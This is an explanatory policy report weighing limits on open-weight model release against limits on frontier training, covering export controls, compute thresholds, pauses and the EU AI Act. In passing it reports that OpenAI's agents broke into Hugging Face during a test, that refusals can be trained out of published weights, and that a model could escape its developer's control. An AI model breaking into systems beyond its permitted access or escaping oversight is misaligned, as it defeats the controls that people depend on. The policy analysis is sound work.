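# Restricting open-weight AI models or restricting frontier training: which is worth fighting for now

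## The question and the 2023 exchange that posed it

Governments can restrict an advanced AI model when a company trains it or when a company releases it for anyone to download. People who want AI made safer disagree about which restriction to fight for. Some want to stop the public release of the most powerful models, since nobody can take a release back. Others would limit only the training of the largest models, whoever trains them, and think campaigning against open release makes enemies for little gain. Both positions appeared in a short exchange in the comments on a newsletter in October 2023, with claims specific enough to test against what has happened since.

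### Weights and who holds them

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs examples through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The weights therefore hold what the model has learned, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, puts them at the centre of the debate about openness.

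Training a leading AI model is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finished weights are a file that anyone can copy. Someone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer, and can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples to change how it behaves.

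A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Some companies offer access only through an app or a website. Others let customers' own software send requests to the model, and a few let customers fine-tune it on the company's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a closed model that customers can fine-tune. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The report's examples are Meta's Llama 4 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

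Strictly, an "open-source" model comes with its training code and information about its training data as well as its weights, under terms that let people use and change it freely. Llama does not qualify, because its licence has restrictions and Meta publishes the code for running the model but not for training it. Many writers ignore the distinction, and nearly everyone did in 2023. It matters less for questions of misuse than one might expect, because a person who wants to strip out a model's refusals needs the weights but not the original training data.

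Under the definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), a user of a closed model sends text into a hidden procedure that may include processing before and after the model, and sometimes more than one model. Some of the developer's safeguards against harmful use are outside the model itself: filters on requests and answers, and staff or software that watch accounts for abuse. Publishing the weights does not carry these safeguards over. It does carry over the refusals trained into the model, but a determined user can train them away. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

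### Two places to put a rule

Frontier training is the training of models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In 2023, the companies doing it were mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Legislators who want to single it out usually need a number, and the most convenient is the amount of computation used in a training run, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which legal duties begin.

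In this report, a training rule applies when someone trains a large model, whatever they later do with the weights. It might require the developer to notify a regulator, test the model or obtain a licence, or forbid training above a certain size. A release rule applies when someone publishes a model's weights. It might require pre-release testing, which measures a model's dangerous capabilities before anyone outside can have it, or forbid publishing models that prove too dangerous.

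The two rules overlap only partly. A company that trains an enormous model and keeps it closed is subject only to the training rule, while one that publishes the model is subject to both. A third company might train a much smaller model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. It could stay under the compute threshold, so that only a release rule would cover it. A hobbyist might download someone else's weights, fine-tune away the refusals and post the result. A training rule aimed at large runs wouldn't cover this, and a release rule would only if it was written to include modified copies.

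### The exchange

Zvi Mowshowitz published "AI #32: Lie Detector", an issue of his weekly newsletter about AI, in October 2023, when open release had become contentious. Meta had released Llama 2 that summer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #20* described that release as an example of a general problem: even if the first developers of a dangerous technology are careful, the technology gets cheaper to build, and a single reckless company can undo everyone else's caution. Then Mistral, a French start-up, released a model without mentioning safety testing in its announcement. The researcher Paul Röttger tried it for twenty minutes and reported that it readily followed even the most malicious instructions.

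Mowshowitz covered this under the heading "Open Source AI is Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This", which he used again six issues later in *AI #38: Let's Make a Deal*. He argued that publishing a model with safeguards amounts to publishing, within about two days, a version that does whatever its user asks. He gave Mistral some credit for not pretending otherwise.

Elsewhere in the same issue, Mowshowitz quoted Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, who had warned people worried about AI against turning hackers and the open-source community into opponents. Mowshowitz wrote that he would rather avoid that too, but did not see how, since he believed human survival required preventing sufficiently powerful open models. A commenter responded to that sentence by arguing that preventing such models was not the right battle to fight at that time. Mowshowitz replied, and the exchange continued.

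The commenter's best-known point was that any regulation that reduces the ability of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic to train big models will also reduce Meta's and Mistral's. The commenter concluded that for most purposes one could forget about openness and ask only "are you training big models at all".

Mowshowitz accepted the premise but disputed that one level of strictness could suit both open and closed models. A model that would be too dangerous to publish may be tolerable if it stays closed and its developer filters and monitors it. A common limit suited to closed models would therefore be too loose for open ones, while one strict enough for open models would be, in his words, a "de facto OS ban" (OS for open source) that also restricted every closed developer. He expected such a law to be much harder to pass than a limit on open models alone, because he thought the closed companies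 together were far more powerful than the open-source advocates, though he granted that the advocates were determined opponents.

The strength of Mowshowitz's objection depends on the kind of training rule. If the rule caps the size of training runs, nobody can publish a model above the cap because nobody may train one, so the difference between open and closed models disappears there. But if the rule allows training on condition that the developer keeps filters running and watches for abuse, publishing the weights makes those conditions meaningless, and his objection holds. The commenter seems to have been thinking of rules that reduce how much anyone trains. Mowshowitz said that harsh enough limits of that kind would be great, but that he could not see how anybody would get them passed.

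The commenter's next argument was about the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI improves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The commenter did not expect this to happen overnight, but did expect it to happen fast enough that open models would hardly matter. The reasoning is presumably that open models lag behind closed ones, so if takeoff is shorter than the lag, every model that matters during it will be closed.

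Mowshowitz did not contest the lag. He asked whether humanity was likely to come through such a takeoff without an extended pause at some point. If not, the ability to slow down is very valuable, and open models take it away. He also asked what the world would look like after a success, with powerful models on private computers everywhere and few ways left to restrict them, and whether the plan was to impose limits once takeoff was well under way and the need was obvious.

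One argument is about who reaches the dangerous capability first and the other is about what anyone can still do afterwards, so they only partly answer each other. The commenter could answer that a pause binding on all large developers would stop Meta too, so open models would also stop advancing. That is right about new training runs, but people could keep improving weights they had already downloaded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which argues for tight control of dangerous models, lists among the risks of open release that improvements made after publication can take a model well beyond what its developer saw in testing.

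The speed argument also doesn't address harm that arrives before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of a published model with expert-level knowledge of viruses in the hands of someone who could not otherwise make a weapon. This harm would not require a takeoff. Other writers reject the premise that open models will stop being relevant. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* criticizes a widely read forecast for mentioning open source only once, in passing, without explaining why open models would disappear.

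The commenter also saw a reason to wait, because he or she expected clear cases of misuse well before superintelligence and expected them to reduce enthusiasm for openness. Mowshowitz thought the same forecast was a reason to start early. In his view of politics, advocates should prepare before a crisis so that they can use it when it comes. He also thought that if something has to be done, one should mostly just say so, without overthinking the tactics.

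He also doubted that advocates of openness would change their minds. He predicted they would treat each release that caused no catastrophe as more evidence that openness is safe, and he could not think of a prominent advocate who had said what would make them reconsider. The commenter thought he misunderstood other people, estimating that most are perhaps five times less open to abstract arguments than readers of such newsletters and five times more responsive to what those around them think. The commenter expected them to change their minds once the danger looked concrete and a consensus formed.

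Both sides make claims that are somewhat hard to reconcile. The commenter's position requires misuse bad enough to change opinion but not so bad that waiting was a mistake, and the misuse has to come from models that supposedly don't matter very much. This could happen, but only in a fairly narrow range of circumstances. Mowshowitz wants to prepare for a crisis that will shift the politics, yet he maintains that the other side won't change its mind. These claims are compatible if he hopes to persuade legislators and the public, which is probably what he meant.

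The commenter asked what a special focus on open source would achieve. In the commenter's view, its main effect was to make people who work on AI safety, long associated with big technology companies, look as if they were "punching down" at small, scrappy communities, and people rally to their group when outsiders attack it. Those communities would look less like underdogs once somebody had used their models to hurt people, so the commenter asked why safety advocates should accept that damage to their image early. The commenter also suspected that part of the appeal was tribal, because Meta, Mistral and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a vocal sceptic of AI danger, made satisfying enemies.

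Mowshowitz attributed the tribalism to advocates of openness. In his experience, they began by attacking their critics' motives and admitted no drawbacks to openness. He thought treating open and closed models alike would leave them slightly less angry but no less opposed, because they objected to all restrictions on principle. He had never seen one of them support, or even fail to oppose, any limit on closed developers other than a requirement to open up.

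An essay from the same year gives him partial support. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published on fast.ai, attacks a white paper that had proposed government oversight of frontier models, and notes that many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. The essay's author, an advocate of openness, was opposing rules that would have fallen on the closed companies first. But the essay also approves of disclosure duties in the European Union's AI Act, as a way for those who use models to get the information they need. So "all restrictions on principle" was too strong for at least this opponent, who objected to control over who may build models but not to telling users what is in them.

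Mowshowitz also argued that unrestricted open models give closed developers an excuse, because they can ask why anyone should limit them while comparable models circulate freely, and that the competition pushes them to move faster. The commenter did not address this argument. If legislators accept the excuse, leaving open models unrestricted weakens the training limits the commenter preferred.

Last, the commenter argued that openness is a strong norm that has served well for basically every technology so far, and that it was already producing valuable work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The newsletter itself contained evidence of this work. Mowshowitz had reprinted a statement by the researcher Andrew Critch, who pointed to studies by Max Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks, Owain Evans and others of what goes on inside open models such as Llama 2, and said the work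 would not be happening without such models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on AI, conceded the benefit but judged it not worth the damage. Mowshowitz also conceded it, but questioned how much of the research had needed Llama 2 in particular. He asked whether a company could have cooperated with the researchers, whether an older and weaker model would have served, and whether outsiders could run tests on weights that stay on the developer's machines. These are fair questions, but they assume that closed companies would let critics in, which in 2023 was mostly a hope.

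Neither of them discussed a third option that others have since proposed, which is to apply the same tests to every capable model and let the results determine how widely it may be released. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release tied to demonstrated safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for thorough testing and independent evaluation of any model suspected of being able to help make weapons of mass destruction, and argues that publishing the weights of one that can would be irresponsible. This resolves part of Mowshowitz's dilemma about strictness, because under a single law a model might pass as a closed service but fail as a download. It would still draw some of the same opposition, since it would mostly block developers who wanted to publish their weights.

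### What evidence can bear on

Much of the exchange consists of predictions about people, and some of it reflects temperament. But it also rests on five questions that facts can help answer.

Both participants in the 2023 exchange assumed that a rule on frontier training would bind the companies that publish weights, and they named an American and a French one. By August 2026, the open-weight competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic named in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) were DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, all Chinese. An American or European training rule does not obviously apply to a laboratory in China. Beijing may act for its own reasons. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without its weights, after years of open releases.

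The commenter's case depends heavily on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which can be measured. If the lag were several years, open models would matter little in almost any takeoff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates a lag of less than one year on prominent benchmarks, and Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla of just over four months. The speed argument can still hold with lags this short, but only if takeoff is very quick.

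Harm prevented is harder to measure. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. It keeps people from blaming an open model for information that anyone could find in a library. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it can mislead, because a series of releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. How much harm each restriction prevents will also depend on the type of harm. A rule on releases does nothing to stop a model from escaping its developer's control before it is published. A rule on training helps against a criminal running a copy with its safeguards removed only if the rule stopped someone from making the original model.

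Mowshowitz himself wrote in the newsletter that restricting open models would be neither cheap nor easy. He took comfort that no important closed model was known to have leaked, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. But keeping closed weights secret is a different task from recalling weights that have been published. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can work only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control once the weights are out. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anybody could implement a ban at all.

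The remaining disagreement is about political consequences. The commenter expected a fight over openness to make enemies of people whom patience would have won over, while Mowshowitz thought those people were already enemies. Both views can be tested against the record of who opposed which bills and why. The charge of attacking underdogs now also has a commercial version, with critics in Tom's Hardware asking whether American companies warn of danger partly because cheaper Chinese models threaten their business. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* opposes limits on open models as a threat to innovation and liberty, but allows that the use of Chinese models in certain infrastructure may deserve discussion.

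## How frontier training can be restricted

Training a frontier model is easier to detect than copying its weights. It takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use so much electricity that the owner has to arrange the supply well in advance. Few companies can afford this, and most of them buy chips from one designer, Nvidia. A government that wants to restrict training therefore knows roughly which companies it would have to deal with.

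A government can find out where large training could happen, but to know whether it is happening, it needs the company's records or its own people inside. From outside, a data centre looks the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* recalls the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests for a similar reason, as nobody could detect them from a distance. Controls on chips require the least inside access, and limits on what a company does with its own unreleased models require the most.

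### Chips and the machines that make them

Under US export controls, anyone selling a sufficiently powerful chip, or equipment for making one, to a buyer in a restricted country already needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The US has controlled sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it has loosened the rules as well as tightened them. In December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, it allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to selected Chinese customers, subject to a government review, an inspection on US territory and a 25% duty. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US still bars from sale to China, but it can train modern large models.

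Smuggling is the obvious way around the chip ban. In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible violations by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* takes this claim from a post on X, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the ban has not kept the best chips from two of the leading open-weight developers.

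They may not have smuggled anything. The controls covered the physical export of chips but not remote access, so a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in Malaysia. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this. It requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China to identify their end users, and it requires additional licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. ETV Bharat reports that the rule took effect immediately, while Singh gives 19 November. It is too recent for anyone to know whether it works. The House has passed a bill extending export controls to remote access. In the Senate, one proposal would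 have the Commerce Department track chips after their sale, and another would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on equipment for Chinese chipmakers.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks chip controls do more good than bans on open models. He argued this in a July 2026 statement, which Anthropic published amid reports that American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger exists whether or not that government publishes the weights. More capable models take more computation, and China can make only a limited number of chips, so he concludes that it cannot overtake the United States without American ones. His second fear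 is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He grants that open-weight models may be riskier here, but points out that legitimate US businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks.

That is a good argument against the ban Amodei describes. It applies less to a release rule, which would bind whoever publishes the weights, and he wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, open or closed. He claims only that chip controls help indirectly against misuse, by hampering training that American law cannot reach. His argument about overtaking depends on how well the controls work, and he accepts that distillation already brings Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier.

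Some also doubt that chip controls would make China more willing to slow down. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. In the case that the newspaper thinks is closest to Amodei's plan, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The sprint ends in the model if the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, but a smaller supply of chips does not end it. A model with four parameters is weak evidence about Beijing, but it suggests that fear of catastrophe matters, and export controls do not change that fear.

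### Data centres and notice of large runs

The November rule makes a data centre's operator find out who is using its chips. A government could require the same of domestic operators by making them register large sites and report any customer who rents more than a set amount of computing power. The operators would do most of the checking. A customer could avoid being reported by renting smaller amounts from several operators or by using shell companies, and a developer with its own data centres would be reporting on itself.

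A duty to give notice of a large training run falls directly on the developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law on companies at or near the frontier. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the first would require a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using one internally, and before general release. A regulator would then learn about a model early enough to influence its training.

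If the duty depends on a compute threshold, developers have a reason to make runs look smaller. A company could stop just below the threshold and resume later, calling it a new run. Counting all the computation that went into a model's weights, including any later rounds of training, would prevent this. It is harder to decide how to treat computation spent elsewhere, since another model, possibly run by another company, can do a great deal of work producing and filtering training examples. The AI Futures Project, a group known for its forecasts of AI development, addresses this problem in a related context. Its tentative proposals from August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*, would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside.

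The more serious problem is that the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that for language models it had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of roughly five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about an eighth of that in two years and a sixty-fourth in four. Across the plausible range, the requirement would fall by a factor of between about three and twenty-eight in two years. A fixed threshold will therefore in time miss models as capable as the ones legislators had in mind, and a limit on chips only delays a capability, for a period nobody can state with much confidence.

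Companies at the frontier mostly use better algorithms to train more capable models, so their training runs stay large and the rule still covers them. A training rule is therefore good at catching the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, but it misses companies that reach the same capability a few years later with much less compute. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold to catch them, but the rule would then cover more and more small developers.

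### Licences and orders to stop

In 2023 the best-known proposal was to require a licence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a licensing regime to a Senate committee in May. In July researchers from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and elsewhere published the white paper that the fast.ai essay attacked. It raised the option of requiring companies to get a licence before training and deploying the most powerful models. Markus Anderljung, one of the lead authors, thought licensing was probably necessary, but said they had made the recommendations less definitive to represent all the authors.

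Opposition to licensing extended beyond advocates of openness. As TIME reported that August, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that supports open-source AI, argued that licensing could concentrate the industry and harm innovation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that preventing unlicensed training would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and doubted that China would follow the same rules. Anthropic also kept its name off the paper because its staff agreed it was too early to discuss licensing. Its co-founder Jack Clark had called licensing "bad policy".

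Anthropic's position has since changed considerably. Two of Amodei's five principles would let the authorities block a model's training as well as its release if tests show an unacceptable risk to society or if its safeguards are too weak for its capabilities. The main difference from a licence is that a company could train without prior approval until an agency objects. This would burden developers less, but the agency must learn of a problem before it can object.

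It is still unclear whom such a law would cover. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Amodei considered slowing the pace either by limiting the computation that companies devote to improving capabilities or by forbidding them to train or deploy models past a certain capability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second option and leaves the thresholds to the regulator, whose choice will determine whether start-ups and open-source developers have to comply.

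Developers cannot get under a capability threshold by using a more efficient algorithm, as they can with a compute threshold. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it, so someone has to test it during training.

### Tests and safety cases during training

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes a series of capability thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. This is close to requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the next step. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the model does.

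Perplexity is convenient for this purpose because a developer can follow it throughout pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The article adds that OpenAI does not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limits. Amodei would leave verification and penalties to the law.

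The AI Futures Project proposes a more demanding version. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much risk each company will create over a given period, and the government would set a maximum, such as an average existential risk of roughly 1% per company per month. The group concedes that this is in one sense enormously high, since the American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but it considers even 1% extremely difficult to achieve during rapid progress. It is not obvious how assessors could tell 1% from 3% for an event that has never happened. Companies would argue for the lower number, and the AI Futures Project lists that pressure among the plan's weaknesses.

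Any such regime depends on inspectors having access to the companies. In his first essay on the subject, in September, Amodei asked frontier companies to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the companies let evaluators in but give them less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He is also sceptical of mandatory risk reports. By his account, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier models, and kept a separate one as its real policy.

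### Limits on internal use

A closed developer can use a new model for months before anyone outside sees it, and one important use is building the next model. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. For this reason, Mowshowitz thinks delaying public releases is the wrong way to slow frontier development. In *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argued that such delays may not slow it at all and would widen the gap between what companies use and what the public can see. He would instead restrict training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models.

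Anthropic is trying a small restriction of this kind on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of about 60 to 90 days when a model is much more capable than its predecessors and lets the regulator extend the wait. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

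Somebody then has to decide which work the restriction covers. Anthropic exempts safety and security research from its 14 days, and TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides what counts as that research and what counts as capabilities work. The AI Futures Project thinks outside auditors could learn to recognise AI research from what a model is doing. The project would ideally exempt safety research too, but would drop the exemption if companies used it as a loophole.

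Open-weight models limit how long such a wait can be. If they trail the frontier by only about four months, as the Mozilla estimate suggests, a laboratory under a nine-month rule would do its research with weaker models than an unregulated competitor could download for free. It would also have the excuse that Mowshowitz warned of in 2023. A wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than the lag. The AI Futures Project partly answers the objection to longer waits. It expects slower American progress to slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less to distil or steal.

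### Pauses and calls for them

The bluntest control is a pause. In the AI Futures Project's simplest version, the government requires companies to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, leaving none for training. A milder version would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code, so they would gain little by passing off other work as safety research. Auditors and whistle-blowers would check the split. Even under a full pause, a company could get ahead by producing training data before the pause began, and its researchers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

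Some people want to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A Future of Life Institute open letter against it has over 50,000 signatories, according to issue 65 of the AI Safety Newsletter. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026 that drew support from people inside the industry, asks for much less. It requests that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

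The letter began with 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives a rough count by employer of almost 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. The signers agreed on little beyond the request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who would prefer that the laboratories first design the mechanisms voluntarily. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking.

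OpenAI endorsed the letter. It also signed an industry letter defending open weights, dated four days earlier according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). This is roughly the combination the commenter recommended in 2023.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons: AI was now speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, followed by common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian countries. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously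 wrong. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might get ahead.

Both companies have also held back some training voluntarily. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it intended to deploy. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned frontier run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, and it has since cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for shared standards.

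Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect its weights better and improve alignment. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei says the company will wait longer if the security and alignment work is not good enough by January.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. TechTrenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the delay, and that it had already disclosed the delay to investors in October as a business risk. A false statement in a prospectus is legally dangerous, so the delay is probably real. Anthropic released several new models that autumn, so customers would hardly have noticed the delay.

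A company that slows down alone falls behind the others, so both want common rules, but antitrust law makes it risky to write them together. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal.

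The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have shown little interest. Donald Trump answered Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### What the law now requires

None of the main frontier AI laws appears to cap the size of a training run or make a developer ask permission before starting one. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. These duties may make a company more careful while it trains, but the company still decides whether to train.

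The legislators who wrote the American laws seem to share this view. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state frontier laws called on the laboratories in September to agree on a common framework for pacing. They described coordinated pacing as probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe, which suggests they do not think their own laws could. Export controls limit training by companies in China and other restricted countries, but the largest runs take place in the United States.

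## Whether rules on frontier developers reach Meta, Mistral and Chinese laboratories

The commenter in the 2023 exchange expected any rule that held back OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic to hold back Meta and Mistral as well. That prediction can't be tested fully yet because no law caps training. A partial test is whether the duties that the main frontier laws place on developers of large models also apply to companies that publish their weights.

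The laws that matter most here are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. None of them exempts the largest models for having public weights, so the commenter was right about how legislators would write such rules. In practice, a lot depends on each law's compute threshold. Some important open-weight models fall below it, and Chinese companies now make many of the strongest ones.

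### Estimating training compute

A common estimate of the computation in a training run is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), then about four more per parameter to calculate how each weight should change.

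Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 for its strictest duties, and well under half of the 10^26 threshold in the three American states.

Many newer models use only part of their network for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Yet V3 was the basis for R1, which drew worldwide attention a month later.

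Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so training it takes about 2.94 × 10^11 FLOP per token. It would cross the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 at about 340 trillion. The first figure is a little more than twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1, which is quite possible for a recent model, while the second is about 22 times as much. Mistral has generally not published how many tokens it trains on, so outsiders can't say whether Large 4 is above the EU threshold, but they can be fairly confident that it is below the American one.

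The formula omits some computation that the state laws count, such as what a model uses to generate many attempted answers during reinforcement learning. Including it could push a model that is just under a threshold over it, but Large 4 would need an enormous amount to reach 10^26.

### The European exemption and where it ends

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Mistral Large 4 would have passed that compute threshold after only 340 billion tokens. Almost every open-weight developer that matters for this dispute therefore has at least one model covered by the EU AI Act.

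The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which has the current text of the Act, lists four basic duties for providers, meaning companies that put a model on the market. They must keep technical documentation ready for regulators, give information to businesses that build the model into their own products, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

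Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Not every open-weight model qualifies. The Llama 3.1 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which is hard to reconcile with a free licence. Mistral's position varies by model, because it has released some under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and others, such as Mistral Large 2, for research only.

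The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is among the most advanced and could do serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes such a risk when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, 2025), but a provider can contest the presumption (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also use other criteria in the Act to designate a model below the threshold. It could therefore designate a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was far more capable than its training compute would suggest, but it would have to make a case for that model individually.

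Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. *Recital 104* of the EU AI Act states that an open licence is not a sufficient reason to exempt a provider from these duties. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $3 billion.

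Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, so the exemption doesn't cover it. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that gives companies a recognised way to comply, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Act still applies to Meta, which, like any company outside the code, has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. That probably means more argument with regulators. Mistral has committed to the code, according to reports cited in *Beyond the Binary*.

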